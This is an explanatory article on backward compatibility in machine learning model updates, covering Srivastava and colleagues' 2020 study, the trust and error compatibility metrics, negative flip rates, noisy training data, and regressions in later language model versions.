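# Megha Srivastava and colleagues on backward compatibility when machine learning models are updated

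## The 2020 paper and the problem it addressed

A machine learning model can become more accurate on average and still fail on cases that its previous version got right. Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems*, measured how much this happens when developers update a model and looked for the causes. The term "backward compatibility" comes from software engineering. A new model is backward compatible to the degree that it stays correct where the old one was correct.

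The models in the paper are all classifiers, programs that give each input, such as a photograph or a loan application, one label from a fixed list ("cat" or "truck", "likely to repay" or "unlikely to repay"). To build one, developers collect a training set, a large number of examples with the right labels attached, and an automatic procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its labels mostly match. They then estimate how well the model will do on new inputs by measuring its accuracy, the share of examples it labels correctly, on a held-out test set of labelled examples not used in training.

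A model update replaces a deployed model with a new version, usually because the new one scores higher on the test set. According to *Creating better AI partners*, a Microsoft Research blog post about earlier work by some of the same people, developers normally judge an upgrade only by the model's measured performance. But a change in accuracy shows only the net effect of fixing old mistakes and introducing new ones. Suppose the old model gets 80 of 100 test cases right and the new one gets 85. The new model may have fixed five old mistakes and made no new ones, or fixed twenty and made fifteen new ones. Its accuracy is the same either way, and only a case-by-case comparison of the two models reveals the fifteen new errors.

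In ordinary software, an update is backward compatible if older programs and files still work with it, as when a new word processor opens last year's documents. Developers can list much of what has to stay the same, such as file formats and command names, and test for it. A classifier comes with no such list, so people learn where it is reliable by using it, then form habits and build other programs based on what they learned.

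Megha Srivastava, Besmira Nushi, Ece Kamar, Shital Shah and Eric Horvitz, all at Microsoft Research, published the 2020 paper that August at KDD, a data mining conference held online. Srivastava was an AI resident at Microsoft Research from fall 2019 to fall 2020, mentored by Nushi and Horvitz. According to her CV, she worked there on nondeterminism in neural network training, where two training runs on the same data can produce different models. She returned to the subject in a 2024 paper with Simran Arora and Dan Boneh on verifiable training, which deals with nondeterminism caused by hardware.

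Srivastava and four colleagues studied updates in which the old and new models share an architecture (the same internal layout) and a set of labels, and the new model is more accurate, since otherwise nobody would want the update. This problem differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses an old task while learning a new one. Here the task stays the same, but the new model still gets some cases wrong that the old model got right.

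### The doctor and her mental model

The idea of compatibility between model versions came from *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019). Gagan Bansal, then a doctoral student at the University of Washington, began this line of research during summer internships at Microsoft Research, according to his thesis, *Three Maxims for Developing Human-Centered AI for Decision Making* (Bansal, 2021). Nushi, Kamar and Horvitz co-wrote both the 2019 and the 2020 papers.

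The 2019 work is about people who take advice from a model. The person accepts or overrides each recommendation and gradually learns from the outcomes when the advice is good. In the paper's example, a doctor has a system that is 95% accurate at predicting whether a patient will return to hospital after discharge. She uses it to decide who should enter a costly support programme, and after a year she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then deploys a new version that is 98% accurate but makes mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor does not know this, so she may take the wrong action for some of them.

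As an invented example, suppose the old system makes 50 mistakes among a thousand patients, all on younger patients, whose cases the doctor reviewed herself. The new system makes only 20, but all on elderly patients, whose cases she no longer reviews. If her reviews are good, she catches almost all of the old system's mistakes, while all 20 of the new system's mistakes reach patients.

Over the year, the doctor built up a mental model, a learned sense of when she can trust the system. Bansal and colleagues define its simplest form as a rule that marks each input "trust" or "don't trust". A good mental model matches the system's error boundary, which separates the inputs the system gets right from those it gets wrong.

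People take time to learn where an AI fails, and they make mistakes along the way. In the companion study *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) followed one player in a simple game with an AI partner that failed on every small circle. She first learned to distrust the AI on small red circles. After losing money on small blue ones, she learned to distrust it on those too. She made another mistake on a red one before working out that colour didn't matter. Most of her wrong decisions came before about round 45. The same study found that players did worse when the AI's errors followed a more complicated rule. In related experiments in the thesis, players also did worse when the errors were partly random.

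The authors used mental models to define what an update should preserve. An update is *locally compatible* with a particular user if the new version is right on every input where the old version was right and that user trusts the system. It is *globally compatible* if the new version is right wherever the old one was, regardless of what users trust. A developer with thousands of users cannot track each person's mental model, so the authors scored updates against the global standard. The 2020 paper calls this score Backward Trust Compatibility (BTC).

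### The user study

To test whether incompatible updates were harmful, the researchers hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, at an average of about $20 an hour. The workers played a game on a platform called CAJA, in which they decided whether each box on an assembly line was defective, with advice from an AI partner named Marvin. They could see a box's shape, colour and size but not its contents. The platform generated the right answers at random, so practice could not teach players to spot a defective box themselves, only to recognise when Marvin was wrong.

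In each round the player either accepted Marvin's label or pressed a "compute" button, which always gave the right answer and earned nothing. Accepting a label paid 4 cents if it was correct and cost 16 cents if it was wrong. Marvin started out 80% accurate, so a player who accepted everything could expect 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents a round, the same as always pressing "compute". A player had to learn the error boundary to make money.

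The game ran for 150 rounds. At round 75 the researchers replaced Marvin with a version that was 85% accurate, and they did so in three different ways for three groups of players:

- **Same error boundary.** Marvin's accuracy went up and the boundary stayed where it was.
- **Compatible error boundary.** The region of errors shrank. If Marvin had failed on blue squares, for instance, he might now fail only on small blue squares, so there were no new errors.
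- **Incompatible error boundary.** The new boundary took in objects that Marvin used to get right.

Players who received the incompatible update ended with lower scores than the researchers estimated for players with no update, even though their partner had become more accurate. The compatible update raised scores. The score curves show players learning the boundary and levelling off, then a disruption at the update and a second period of learning. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), a shorter workshop version by the same six authors, attributes the loss to that second period, when players had to relearn where Marvin failed.

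This result depends heavily on the payoffs. A player who knew exactly when Marvin erred could expect 3.2 cents a round before the update and 3.4 cents after it. Over the remaining 75 rounds, the extra accuracy was therefore worth about 15 cents, but accepting a single new error cost 16 cents, enough to cancel the whole benefit. The researchers set the penalty high on purpose to imitate high-stakes work, which seems fair for some medical decisions. The short game also made the update look worse, because players have to relearn only once, while the gain in accuracy lasts as long as people use the system. In a much longer game, the incompatible group might well have ended ahead. The study is therefore good evidence that a more accurate model can make a team perform worse, but weak evidence about how often that happens.

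The comparison with "no update" also has a weakness, because no group played all 150 rounds with the old Marvin. Bansal explains in the thesis that the researchers took scores from an earlier experiment and extended the line, assuming that players had stopped improving by round 75. If players would have kept improving, the incompatible update did more harm than the graph shows and the compatible one did less good.

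The setting was also artificial. The researchers wanted a game in which nobody could be an expert, so that differences in skill would not affect the results. A real doctor, however, knows medicine and might stop to check a strange recommendation about an elderly patient. Bansal accepts that a mental model of the adviser matters much less when a person can quickly check the advice.

Nobody told the players where Marvin now failed, so they also had to discover the new errors by being penalized for them. That is harsh, though perhaps realistic. Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023), in *What Lies Beneath?*, tried something similar on a real task, identifying people in portraits from the American Civil War. Each of 252 participants ran eight searches with a face recognition model, and for each search the system picked at random between a 2017 model and a 2021 one. After every search except the first,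 participants judged whether the model was the same as in the previous search. They were right 48.87% of the time, about the same as guessing, even though the old model returned 378 candidates on average, the new one returned 20, and the screen displayed the count.

Eight searches, with the model switching back and forth, are too few for anyone to build the kind of trust the doctor had. The experiment therefore tests whether people notice a change and does not measure how much a change would hurt an experienced user. Still, the participants were looking for a change and could not reliably find one. Telling users about an update might help. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites one study in which doing so helped to repair users' trust after failures, and another in which users often kept trusting a system after an update had made it worse. The doctor has the second problem, and a notice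 alone would not tell her which patients to worry about.

### What the 2020 paper added

In the game, the researchers added the new errors by hand. To see whether ordinary retraining also produces them, Bansal and colleagues trained classifiers on 200 examples, trained new ones on 5,000, and compared each pair. The tasks were predicting whether a convict would reoffend, whether a hospital patient would die and whether a borrower would fail to repay. Every new classifier was better than its predecessor, but across the three tasks and two types of model, the new versions kept only 40% to 76% of the old versions' correct answers.

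The lowest figure came from a simple statistical classifier for hospital deaths. A model trained on 200 examples is weak, and some of its correct answers were probably luck, so these figures may overstate the effect of updating a mature product. The paper also proposed adding a penalty for new errors during training, but it did not investigate where those errors come from.

Srivastava and colleagues took up that question, and wrote that to their knowledge nobody had yet studied the causes by experiment. They trained pairs of models on five datasets, including credit records, handwritten digits and film reviews. The models ranged from logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to BERT, a neural network for language. In some pairs, they gave the new model a larger training set and deliberately added mistakes to it, because developers who want more data quickly often have to accept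 lower quality. In other pairs, new errors appeared even though the two training sets were identical and only the random element in training differed.

Bansal and colleagues had thought mainly about people who depend on a model. In their 2020 paper, Srivastava and colleagues also considered software that takes a model's output as its input, such as a fraud filter that checks the company names a text-reading model finds on receipts. A player in the game who loses 16 cents can work out what has changed, but a hand-written rule in such software stays the same until somebody edits it, and the people who maintain the rule may not know that the model was updated.

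Dependent software is also the reason for a second measure, Backward Error Compatibility (BEC), which is the share of the new model's mistakes that the old model also made. Engineers may already have built workarounds for the old mistakes, but they have none for the new ones.

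## Measuring whether an update adds new errors

Comparing the old and new models on each test case sorts the cases into four groups: both models are right, both are wrong, the new model corrects an old error, or the new model adds an error. The table shows 1,000 cases, with figures rounded from the 2020 paper's character-recognition experiment.

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
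| **Old model right** | 570 (both right) | 70 (new errors) | 640 |
| **Old model wrong** | 200 (repaired) | 160 (both wrong) | 360 |
| **Total** | 770 | 230 | 1,000 |

Accuracy rises from 64% to 77%, a net gain of 130 cases.

The two scores that Srivastava and colleagues defined come straight from such a table. BTC is the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right:

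BTC = both right ÷ (both right + new errors) = 570 ÷ 640 ≈ 89%

BEC is the share of old mistakes among the new model's 230:

BEC = both wrong ÷ (both wrong + new errors) = 160 ÷ 230 ≈ 70%

Both scores are 100% when there are no new errors. The authors added BEC because BTC can be high even when most of the new model's mistakes are new. Suppose accuracy rises from 95% to 98%, as it did for the doctor's system, and all of the updated model's mistakes are new. Out of 1,000 patients, the old model was right about 950, and the updated one is still right about 930 of them. BTC is 97.9%, which is high but is the lowest value possible here, because a model that makes only 20 mistakes cannot be wrong about more than 20 of those 950 patients. BEC is 0% because the old model made none of those 20 mistakes.

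BEC is imprecise when the updated model makes few mistakes. In that example it is calculated from only 20 cases, so each one changes the score by 5 points. If ten of the 20 were old mistakes, BEC would be 50%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 30% to 70%. Even a large test set may not help much. In the 2020 paper, a model for handwritten digits reached 99.4% accuracy on 12,000 test images, which leaves only about 72 mistakes.

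BEC also falls when the new model repairs more old mistakes. If the new model in the table had repaired 300 cases instead of 200 and still made 70 new errors, BEC would drop from 70% to 46%, although people who relied on the old model's correct answers would be no worse off than with 200 repairs. A low BEC is therefore a good reason to examine the new errors before deciding whether to reject an update.

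The two scores describe the same 70 cases with different denominators. As a share of all test cases, new errors equal the old model's accuracy times (1 − BTC). They also equal the new model's error rate times (1 − BEC). Therefore:

old accuracy × (1 − BTC) = (1 − new accuracy) × (1 − BEC)

In the example, both sides equal 7%. Anyone who knows the two accuracies and one of the scores can calculate the other score, which is a useful check on published figures.

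### Negative flip rates

Many later papers report a negative flip rate instead, but they don't all define it the same way. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) divides the number of new errors by the total number of test cases, which gives 70 ÷ 1,000 = 7% in the example. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides it by the number of cases the old model got right, which gives 70 ÷ 640 = 10.9%, or 1 − BTC.

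The difference grows when the old model is weak. In *RAGFlip*, Irankhah and Arif (2026) replaced BM25, a standard keyword search method, with newer neural search models and checked whether each method found a relevant passage in its top ten results. On 648 financial questions, BM25 succeeded 306 times, and a replacement called E5 failed on 38 of those. Irankhah and Arif divide by the 306 successes and report a negative flip rate of 12.4%. Under Yan and colleagues' definition, which divides by all 648 questions, the rate would be 5.9%.

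Neither version shows how many new errors to expect from two models with given accuracies, so Yan and colleagues also calculate the number expected if the models made their mistakes independently. In the example, the new model is wrong 23% of the time, so it would get about 147 of the old model's 640 correct cases wrong. It actually gets 70 wrong, a little under half as many. With independent mistakes, BTC would equal the new model's accuracy (77%) and BEC would equal the old model's error rate (36%), so scores near those values suggest that the new model has kept almost none of the old one's particular strengths.

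All these numbers depend on what counts as a right answer. A clinical risk model gives each patient a probability, and somebody has to choose the cut-off for "high risk". BTC changes with that cut-off, and according to *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility* (2023), a bad choice can make a good model look poor. Irankhah and Arif found a similar problem with questions that need several passages. The three new search models lost about 2% of BM25's successes when finding one relevant passage was enough, but 12% to 17% when a method had to find every relevant passage.

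### The retraining baseline

Before testing real updates, Srivastava and colleagues set a baseline by measuring how many new errors come from retraining on the same data. Results can vary between runs because training usually starts with random internal numbers and takes the examples in random order.

Srivastava and colleagues used credit records from FICO, a credit-scoring company, and a logistic regression model that sorts applicants into two risk classes. In each trial they trained two models on the same 6,000 records with different random seeds and tested both on another 1,973. Over 25 trials, the average accuracy was 70.5%, BTC was 94.5% and BEC was 78.3%. Going by the BTC figure, changing only the seed turned about 77 correct answers into mistakes per trial.

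On the credit task, an update with a BTC of 94% has added about as many new errors as plain retraining would, while a BTC of 85% would suggest that something in the new data or method is causing extra errors. The effect also appears in much larger models. Yan and colleagues compared two image classifiers that differed only in their random starting numbers. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they differed on 10.4% of the test photographs. If half of those differences are new errors, BTC is about 93% and BEC about 76%.

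Srivastava and colleagues call the baseline an upper bound on compatibility, which seems too strong, because a large enough gain in accuracy can raise BTC above it. In the 95%-to-98% example, BTC cannot fall below 97.9%. Developers can also start training the new model from the old model's weights instead of random ones. The researchers did this in their later experiments because it improved both accuracy and compatibility.

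The baseline also depends on how the team trains its model. Logistic regression has one best solution for a given dataset, so two runs that reach it should agree almost everywhere. Some of the disagreement in the credit experiment therefore probably comes from stopping before that point, and longer training might reduce it. A team should measure the baseline with its own model and training method, because a figure from another paper may not apply.

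Another problem with the credit figures is that the printed averages do not satisfy the identity above. With both models at 70.5% accuracy and a BTC of 94.5%, new errors make up 3.9% of all cases, and BEC should be about 87%. The printed BEC of 78.3% implies that new errors make up 6.4% of cases, or about 126 applicants rather than 77. Averaging over trials cannot explain a gap of that size, because the results varied too little between trials. These calculations are based on the published numbers and do not appear in the paper. Retraining clearly added new errors either way, but the exact size of this baseline is uncertain.

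The authors then asked three questions about the cases that changed.

The new errors tended to be cases where the models gave the two classes nearly equal probability, so a small shift could change the answer. But one model or the other was sometimes highly confident, which worried Srivastava and colleagues because people and software rely most on confident predictions.

Sheng and Lu found a similar but weaker pattern in language models. They tested whether the old model's low confidence in an answer predicted that an update would break it, using a score where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Across five updates, low confidence was a useful warning on one set of multiple-choice questions, with scores of 0.74 to 0.84, but close to worthless on one set of programming problems, with scores of 0.44 to 0.64.

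**Did the models struggle with them during training?** Training goes through the data many times, and a model sometimes gets a case right on one pass and wrong on a later one. Earlier researchers had called this a forgetting event. Srivastava and colleagues counted such events on a separate set of validation cases and did the count for both models in each pair:

| Group of cases | Average forgetting events per case, in the two counts |
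|---|---|
| Both models right | 0.51 and 0.56 |
| Both models wrong | 0.83 and 0.91 |
| One right, the other wrong | 1.52 and 1.77 |

Cases that changed between models had switched between right and wrong during training about three times as often as cases both models got right, and also more often than cases both models got wrong. The latter makes sense, because a case can be forgotten only after the model has got it right. The cases that changed are therefore probably borderline ones rather than the hardest ones. Counting forgetting events requires checking the model throughout training, whereas comparing two finished models takes one pass at the end.

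The new errors were only partly the same from one pair of models to the next. As Srivastava and colleagues added more pairs, the number of distinct test cases that had changed at least once rose steeply over the first five pairs, then levelled off at about 800, or 40.5% of the test set. That is roughly ten times the number of new errors in a typical pair, going by BTC. They warn that two pairs might have no new errors in common. A developer who retrains once and lists the new errors has therefore found only a small part of the cases at risk, though several more runs could find most of them.

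### When a language model's answers vary

The classifiers in the 2020 paper normally give the same label for the same input. Language models often give different answers to the same question, because they build an answer piece by piece and usually choose each piece partly at random. A setting called temperature controls the randomness. When it is set to zero, the model always chooses the most likely next piece, which in theory should make its answers repeatable.

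In practice, small rounding errors can still change a language model's answers. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, ran Meta's Llama 3.1 8B twice with the same command on about 25,000 test questions, and 1.3% of the scores changed between right and wrong. Up to 2.8% changed when they switched the hardware or software that ran the model, which should not affect the answers. Overall accuracy barely changed. This is the language-model counterpart of the retraining baseline, but without any retraining.

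Kübler and colleagues use the same four groups to test whether a model has become worse overall. If overall accuracy hasn't changed, a case that flips is equally likely to be a repair or a new error, so a clear surplus of new errors is evidence of decline. The test excludes cases that both models get right or both get wrong. The update in the table, with 200 repairs and 70 new errors, would easily pass. That is the correct result for overall accuracy, but it doesn't help someone who depends on the 70 cases that are now wrong.

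In *EUREKA*, Balachandran, Chen and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to measure new errors in large language models. Their co-author Nushi had worked on both earlier papers. The team cited BTC and BEC but replaced them with two simpler figures, "progress" (the share of test cases on which the new model does better) and "regress" (the share on which it does worse).

They compared older and newer versions of Claude, GPT and Llama and found regress in all three families. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Claude 3 Opus, regress was between 5% and 15% in each of six disciplines on a test of college-level questions with images. GPT-4o scored only 0.4 points higher than GPT-4 Turbo on that test, with similar amounts of progress and regress. On a task that asked for lists of books, GPT-4o gave less complete answers than an earlier GPT-4 on 20.1% of queries and more complete ones on 11.5%.

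In the same report, the team asked each model 150 of the image questions three times at temperature zero, and GPT-4 Turbo's results varied on 10.7% of them. The regress figures do not separate this variation from changes caused by the update, so some of the regress may be noise.

Researchers have to ask each question many times to tell the two apart. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) tested two pairs of small models (Llama 3 and 3.1, and Qwen 2.5 and 3) on 2,000 multiple-choice questions, asking each model every question ten times. He analyzed each question's share of right answers with a method from clinical psychology for deciding whether a patient has really changed between two tests.

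For the Llama pair, he compared the results with a test that took one answer from each model at temperature zero. That test flagged 329 questions as changed, but 83 of them had not reliably changed according to his method. It also missed 179 of the 425 questions that his method found had reliably changed. The 83 questions are 25% of those flagged and about 5% of those unchanged, though the abstract describes them as 25% of the unchanged questions.

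These numbers are less reliable than they look. In some places the paper reports 426 reliably changed questions for Llama, but its separate counts of improvements and deteriorations add up to 591. For Qwen, the 254 deteriorations were fewer than the 299 that could arise from randomly relabelling the versions, so they are not good evidence of real decline.

The method also seems too lenient. It applies one margin of error to every question, and for Llama a difference of two right answers in ten counts as reliable. Yet if both versions had a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, they would differ by two or more about half the time. Cacioli lists the single margin of error as a limitation, although he argues that there is even more change when the margin is finer. His suggestion that three samples per question are enough has a similar weakness, since it relies on an overall reliability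 figure that depends heavily on questions the models always get right or always get wrong.

Xu and Wu (2026) provide much stronger evidence in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*. They tested GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 900 questions each, covering graduate-level knowledge, olympiad mathematics and following instructions, and asked each question 50 times. They counted a question as reliably worse only if its share of right answers fell by at least 20 points and the drop was statistically significant after correcting for the number of questions. As a check, they shuffled the version labels 1,000 times and found no reliable changes.

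Xu and Wu tested three possible upgrades on three sets of questions, making nine comparisons. In every comparison, the newer model was reliably better on some questions and reliably worse on others. In the six where average accuracy rose, it was reliably worse on between 4.4% and 8.3% of questions. On olympiad mathematics, for example, GPT-5.5 scored 7.3 points higher than GPT-5.4, but it was reliably better on 17 questions in 100 and reliably worse on six. Xu and Wu deliberately picked question sets that these models sometimes fail, so the rates may well be lower in easier everyday work.

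They also checked what a developer would have seen from one answer per model. Across the nine comparisons, single answers showed 175 new errors, of which 87 were reliable declines. The full data contained 202 reliable declines, so the single answers missed 115, ten of which looked like repairs. BTC or a negative flip rate from one run can therefore roughly indicate how much has changed, but it is a poor guide to which questions got worse.

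Even with repeated runs, someone still has to decide what counts as a right answer. On the instruction-following questions, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points lower than GPT-5.5 under strict marking, but only 0.04 points lower under looser marking that forgave small differences in format. A person reading the answers might not notice any decline, but a program that expects an exact format could stop working.

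## Finding where the new errors fall and what they break

Retraining on the same data already adds some new errors, but most real updates also bring in new data. Srivastava and colleagues focused on a common case they call a noisy model update. A team trains its first model on a small dataset in which every label has been checked by hand. Later it wants the model to handle more varied inputs, but checking a much larger dataset by hand would cost too much. So the team pays online workers to label examples quickly, or collects pictures from social media and uses the tags as labels. The larger dataset contains more mistakes, but the new model is often more accurate because it learned from many more examples.

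Mistakes in cheap data tend to cluster. An Instagram search for "book" brings up books, but also inspirational quotes and travel destinations, so a dataset built from such tags could have many bad labels for books and very few for trucks. Srivastava and colleagues were mainly interested in clustered mistakes because evenly spread ones are more likely to lower overall accuracy, which would give a team less reason to release the update.

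### Adding mistakes to one group

To control where the mistakes fell, Srivastava and colleagues added their own to two standard image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten categories). For MNIST, they trained the old model, a small three-layer neural network, on 4,800 images and the new one on 48,000. For CIFAR-10, they used ResNet-18, a larger network, with 10,000 images for the old model and 50,000 for the new one. The larger training sets included the smaller ones, and each new model started from the old model's weights.

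They tried three kinds of mistake and varied how common each one was:

| Kind of mistake | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped labels | Some 0s labelled "6" and some 6s labelled "0" | Some cars labelled "truck" and some trucks labelled "car" |
| Obscured images | Some 0s with about 20% of the picture covered | Some cars with about 20% of the picture covered |
| Out-of-task images | Pictures of 0 labelled "6", in a task with no category for 0 | Pictures of trucks labelled "cat", in a task with no category for trucks |

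The last example is less silly than it looks, because Caterpillar sells trucks under the name Cat.

With 30% of the labels swapped, the new models were more accurate than the old ones, both overall and on the affected classes. Backward trust compatibility (BTC) fell slightly, but backward error compatibility (BEC) fell clearly, so a larger share of the new models' mistakes were ones the old models had not made. A team that checked only accuracy, even class by class, would have seen only improvement. When more than about 40% of the labels were swapped, accuracy on the affected classes began to drop, while overall accuracy was still higher than before the update.

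Class accuracy probably held up for so long because most of the labels were still right. If 30% of the 0s carry the label "6", a model that follows the majority still learns to call them 0. At 50%, the labels no longer indicate which digit is which. BEC can change when far fewer labels are wrong, especially on MNIST, where the new model makes so few mistakes that another 30 new errors would be 0.25% of the test images but almost 30% of all its mistakes.

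Obscured images did less damage. On MNIST, BEC started to fall early, while accuracy on the digit 0 stayed stable until a large share of the 0s were obscured. On CIFAR-10, the loss of compatibility was small. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that the old CIFAR-10 model was already poor at recognising cars, so the obscured images mostly hurt cases it already got wrong. Developers sometimes cover parts of training images on purpose because this can stop a model from memorising them. That benefit may explain why compatibility fell sharply only when more than 80% of the target images were obscured.

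Out-of-task images had a wider effect. On MNIST, Srivastava and colleagues contaminated only the class "6" with them, but new errors also became more common among the digits 2, 5 and 9. A team that suspects one batch of labels therefore needs to check the other classes too.

Srivastava and colleagues recommend using the new errors to trace the bad data. When 50% of labels were swapped, or 80% of the target images were obscured, the affected classes stood out clearly among the new errors. Those noise levels are very high, though, and the pattern would be harder to see at lower ones.

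### A group that class accuracy hides

Srivastava and colleagues tested whether monitoring accuracy for each class is enough to catch new errors, using IMDB film reviews that a model has to label positive or negative. They imagined a team that collects reviews from many websites and turns the star ratings into labels. If a comedy site changes its page layout, the collecting program may start to match reviews with the wrong ratings. The wrong labels then affect comedies, which appear in both the positive and the negative class.

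For this experiment they used BERT, training the old model on 400 reviews and the new one on 1,600. They reversed the labels on some of the training reviews containing the word "comedy". When they reversed 40% to 47% of these labels, the new model was more accurate than the old one on both positive and negative reviews, but less accurate on comedy reviews. At 47%, comedy reviews made up 59.5% of the new errors, compared with 20% when no labels were reversed.

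The test set had only 400 reviews, so the 59.5% must come from a small number of new errors. If there were 37, 22 would be comedies, and the 95% confidence interval would run from about 43% to 74%. Even the low end is well above 20%, so the concentration is probably real, though its size is uncertain. The range from 40% to 47% is also narrow, and nearly half of the comedy labels have to be wrong to reach it. The experiment shows that accuracy per class can miss a damaged group, but gives little idea of how often that happens.

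A big advantage of listing the new errors is that nobody has to decide in advance which groups to check, though somebody still has to notice what the errors have in common. Srivastava and colleagues knew to look for comedies because they had changed the comedy labels themselves. A team without that knowledge could sort the new errors by whatever it has on record, such as source, date, language or topic, and compare each group's share of the new errors with its share of the cases the old model got right. A group that makes up 10% of the old successes but 40% of the new errors deserves a closer look.

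### The receipt-fraud calculation

The paper's last experiment examines how the new errors affect the receipt-fraud filter, which checks each company name from the text-reading model against a blacklist of known fakes. The blacklist includes "Nlke", with a lowercase L instead of an "i", and "G00gle", with two zeros. The filter works only if the model reads the fake name exactly as printed. If the model reads "G00gle" as "Google", the receipt passes the filter.

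Srivastava and colleagues simulated the text-reading step with Chars74K, a dataset of character images in 62 classes (ten digits, 26 capitals and 26 lowercase letters). The old model was trained on 4,960 clean images, and the new one on 24,800 images with 25% label noise that swapped "i" with "l" and "o" with "0", as hurried human labellers might. The earlier table of 1,000 cases uses figures from this update, which raised accuracy from 64% to 77%. Both BTC and BEC were below the retraining baseline for this task.

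Almost half of the new errors came from just three characters:

| Character | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Share of new errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit "0" | 89% | 10% | 19% |
| Lowercase "l" | 77% | 17% | 16% |
| Capital "Z" | 79% | 21% | 13% |

If new errors were spread evenly over the 62 characters, these three would account for about 5% of them. The fall for "0" is surprisingly steep, given that swapping 30% of the labels on MNIST did not lower accuracy on the affected digits. This may be because "0" has two lookalikes in this task, "o" and "O". The labels for capital "O" stayed clean, so it may have become the safer guess for any round shape.

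Srivastava and colleagues did not change the labels for "Z". Capital "Z" and lowercase "z" have nearly the same shape, so a small change in the model might make it mistake one for the other. If that is what happened, a filter that ignores capitals would not be affected.

To estimate the effect on the filter, the authors assumed that one misread character is enough to let a fake name through. They also treated the characters as independent, so the chance of reading the whole word correctly is the accuracy on each character multiplied together:

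error(word) = 1 − accuracy(c₁) × accuracy(c₂) × … × accuracy(cₙ)

The paper reports that the error for "Nlke" rose from 55% with the old model to 86.4% with the new one. The old model read the whole word correctly 45% of the time and the "l" 77% of the time, so it must have read the other three letters correctly 0.45 ÷ 0.77 ≈ 58% of the time. The same calculation for the new model gives 0.136 ÷ 0.17 = 80%. The new model was therefore better at "N", "k" and "e" taken together, but its drop in accuracy on the "l", from 77% to 17%, outweighed that gain. For "ZUP", a fake version of the soft drink 7up, the error rose from 49% to 84.6%.

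The paper's figure of 99.01% for the new model's error on "G00gle" does not follow from its accuracies for individual characters. The word contains two zeros and an "l", and the model reads all three correctly only 0.10 × 0.10 × 0.17 = 0.17% of the time. Even if it read every other letter correctly, its error would be about 99.8%. The discrepancy hardly matters in practice, because the old model already had an error of 85.3% on this word, so the filter would have missed most "G00gle" receipts before the update too.

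The independence assumption is more of a problem, because the characters in a printed name usually share a font. A model that misreads the first zero in "G00gle" will probably misread the second one too. A weaker version of the result doesn't need this assumption. A model can't read a word correctly more often than it reads the word's hardest character correctly, so the new model would misread "Nlke" at least 83% and "G00gle" at least 90% of the time.

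Those limits still assume that the test accuracies hold for real receipts and that the filter needs an exact match. A filter that accepted near matches would catch more fakes but might also flag real Google receipts. Nobody ran a fraud filter or counted missed receipts, so the calculation convincingly explains how an update could cause losses but gives no evidence of how large they would be.

This can also happen without noisy data. Srivastava and colleagues point out that developers might improve a text-reading model by making it favour likely words. The model would then "correct" "G00gle" to "Google", which helps most users but defeats the filter.

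### Pipelines that researchers ran

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, tested a complete pipeline of the kind self-driving cars might use. One model estimates depth from a pair of camera images, and other models use its output to find cars and pedestrians. The researchers replaced the depth model with a better one, which lowered the average error from 1.28 to 1.21, and then retrained the detection models to work with it. Car detection still got worse. One detector's precision score fell from 39.91 to 38.75 out of 100, and another's fell from 33.64 to 32.78.

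The new depth model was more accurate close to the camera but less accurate far away, where most of the cars were. One pedestrian detector's score fell from 34.4 to 27.6, even though the researchers evaluated pedestrian detection only within 20 metres, where the depth estimates had improved. When they trained the detector only on nearby pedestrians, the new depth model gave better results than the old one.

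The drops for cars are small and could partly be chance, though they appeared with both detectors. The pedestrian result is more useful to someone judging an update, because it suggests that the downstream model may need different training data as well as retraining.

Irankhah and Arif followed individual cases through a pipeline, which Wu and colleagues did not. In their study the first component is a search method that finds passages, and the second is a language model that answers questions from them. The neural replacements for BM25, the keyword method, were BGE, E5 and SPLADE, and the counts below require only one relevant passage in the top ten. For comparison, they also made two small changes to BM25's own settings, which serves a similar purpose to the retraining baseline:

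| Question set | BM25 successes | Lost with a new model | Repaired by a new model | Lost after changing BM25's settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (3,452 questions) | 1,600 | 63–97 | 1,137–1,422 | 20–23 |
| HotpotQA (7,405) | 6,484 | 125–156 | 708–747 | 9 |
| FiQA, on finance (648) | 306 | 28–38 | 117–184 | 2–4 |

Every replacement fixed far more searches than it broke, but it broke several times as many as a change of settings did. E5 broke the fewest searches on Natural Questions, 63, but its developers had used that dataset in training, so the count may be misleadingly low.

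On HotpotQA and FiQA, losses were more common where BM25 had barely succeeded. On FiQA, BGE lost 3.6% of BM25's successes when BM25 had ranked a relevant passage first, and 20% when the first relevant passage ranked sixth to tenth. The second group had only 60 questions, but the pattern fits the 2020 finding that new errors tend to be borderline cases. On Natural Questions, the rank made little difference.

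To test whether losing a passage changes the answer, Irankhah and Arif gave the HotpotQA questions and the retrieved passages to Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model from 2024. Among the questions whose search had broken, a correct answer became wrong in 24 of 143 cases for BGE, 33 of 156 for E5 and 19 of 125 for SPLADE, or between 15% and 21%. In most of the other cases, the language model had already answered wrongly with BM25's passages. Across all three retrievers, 76 of the 79 answers that had been correct became wrong. A language model that answered more of these questions correctly from BM25's passages might therefore lose more correct answers.

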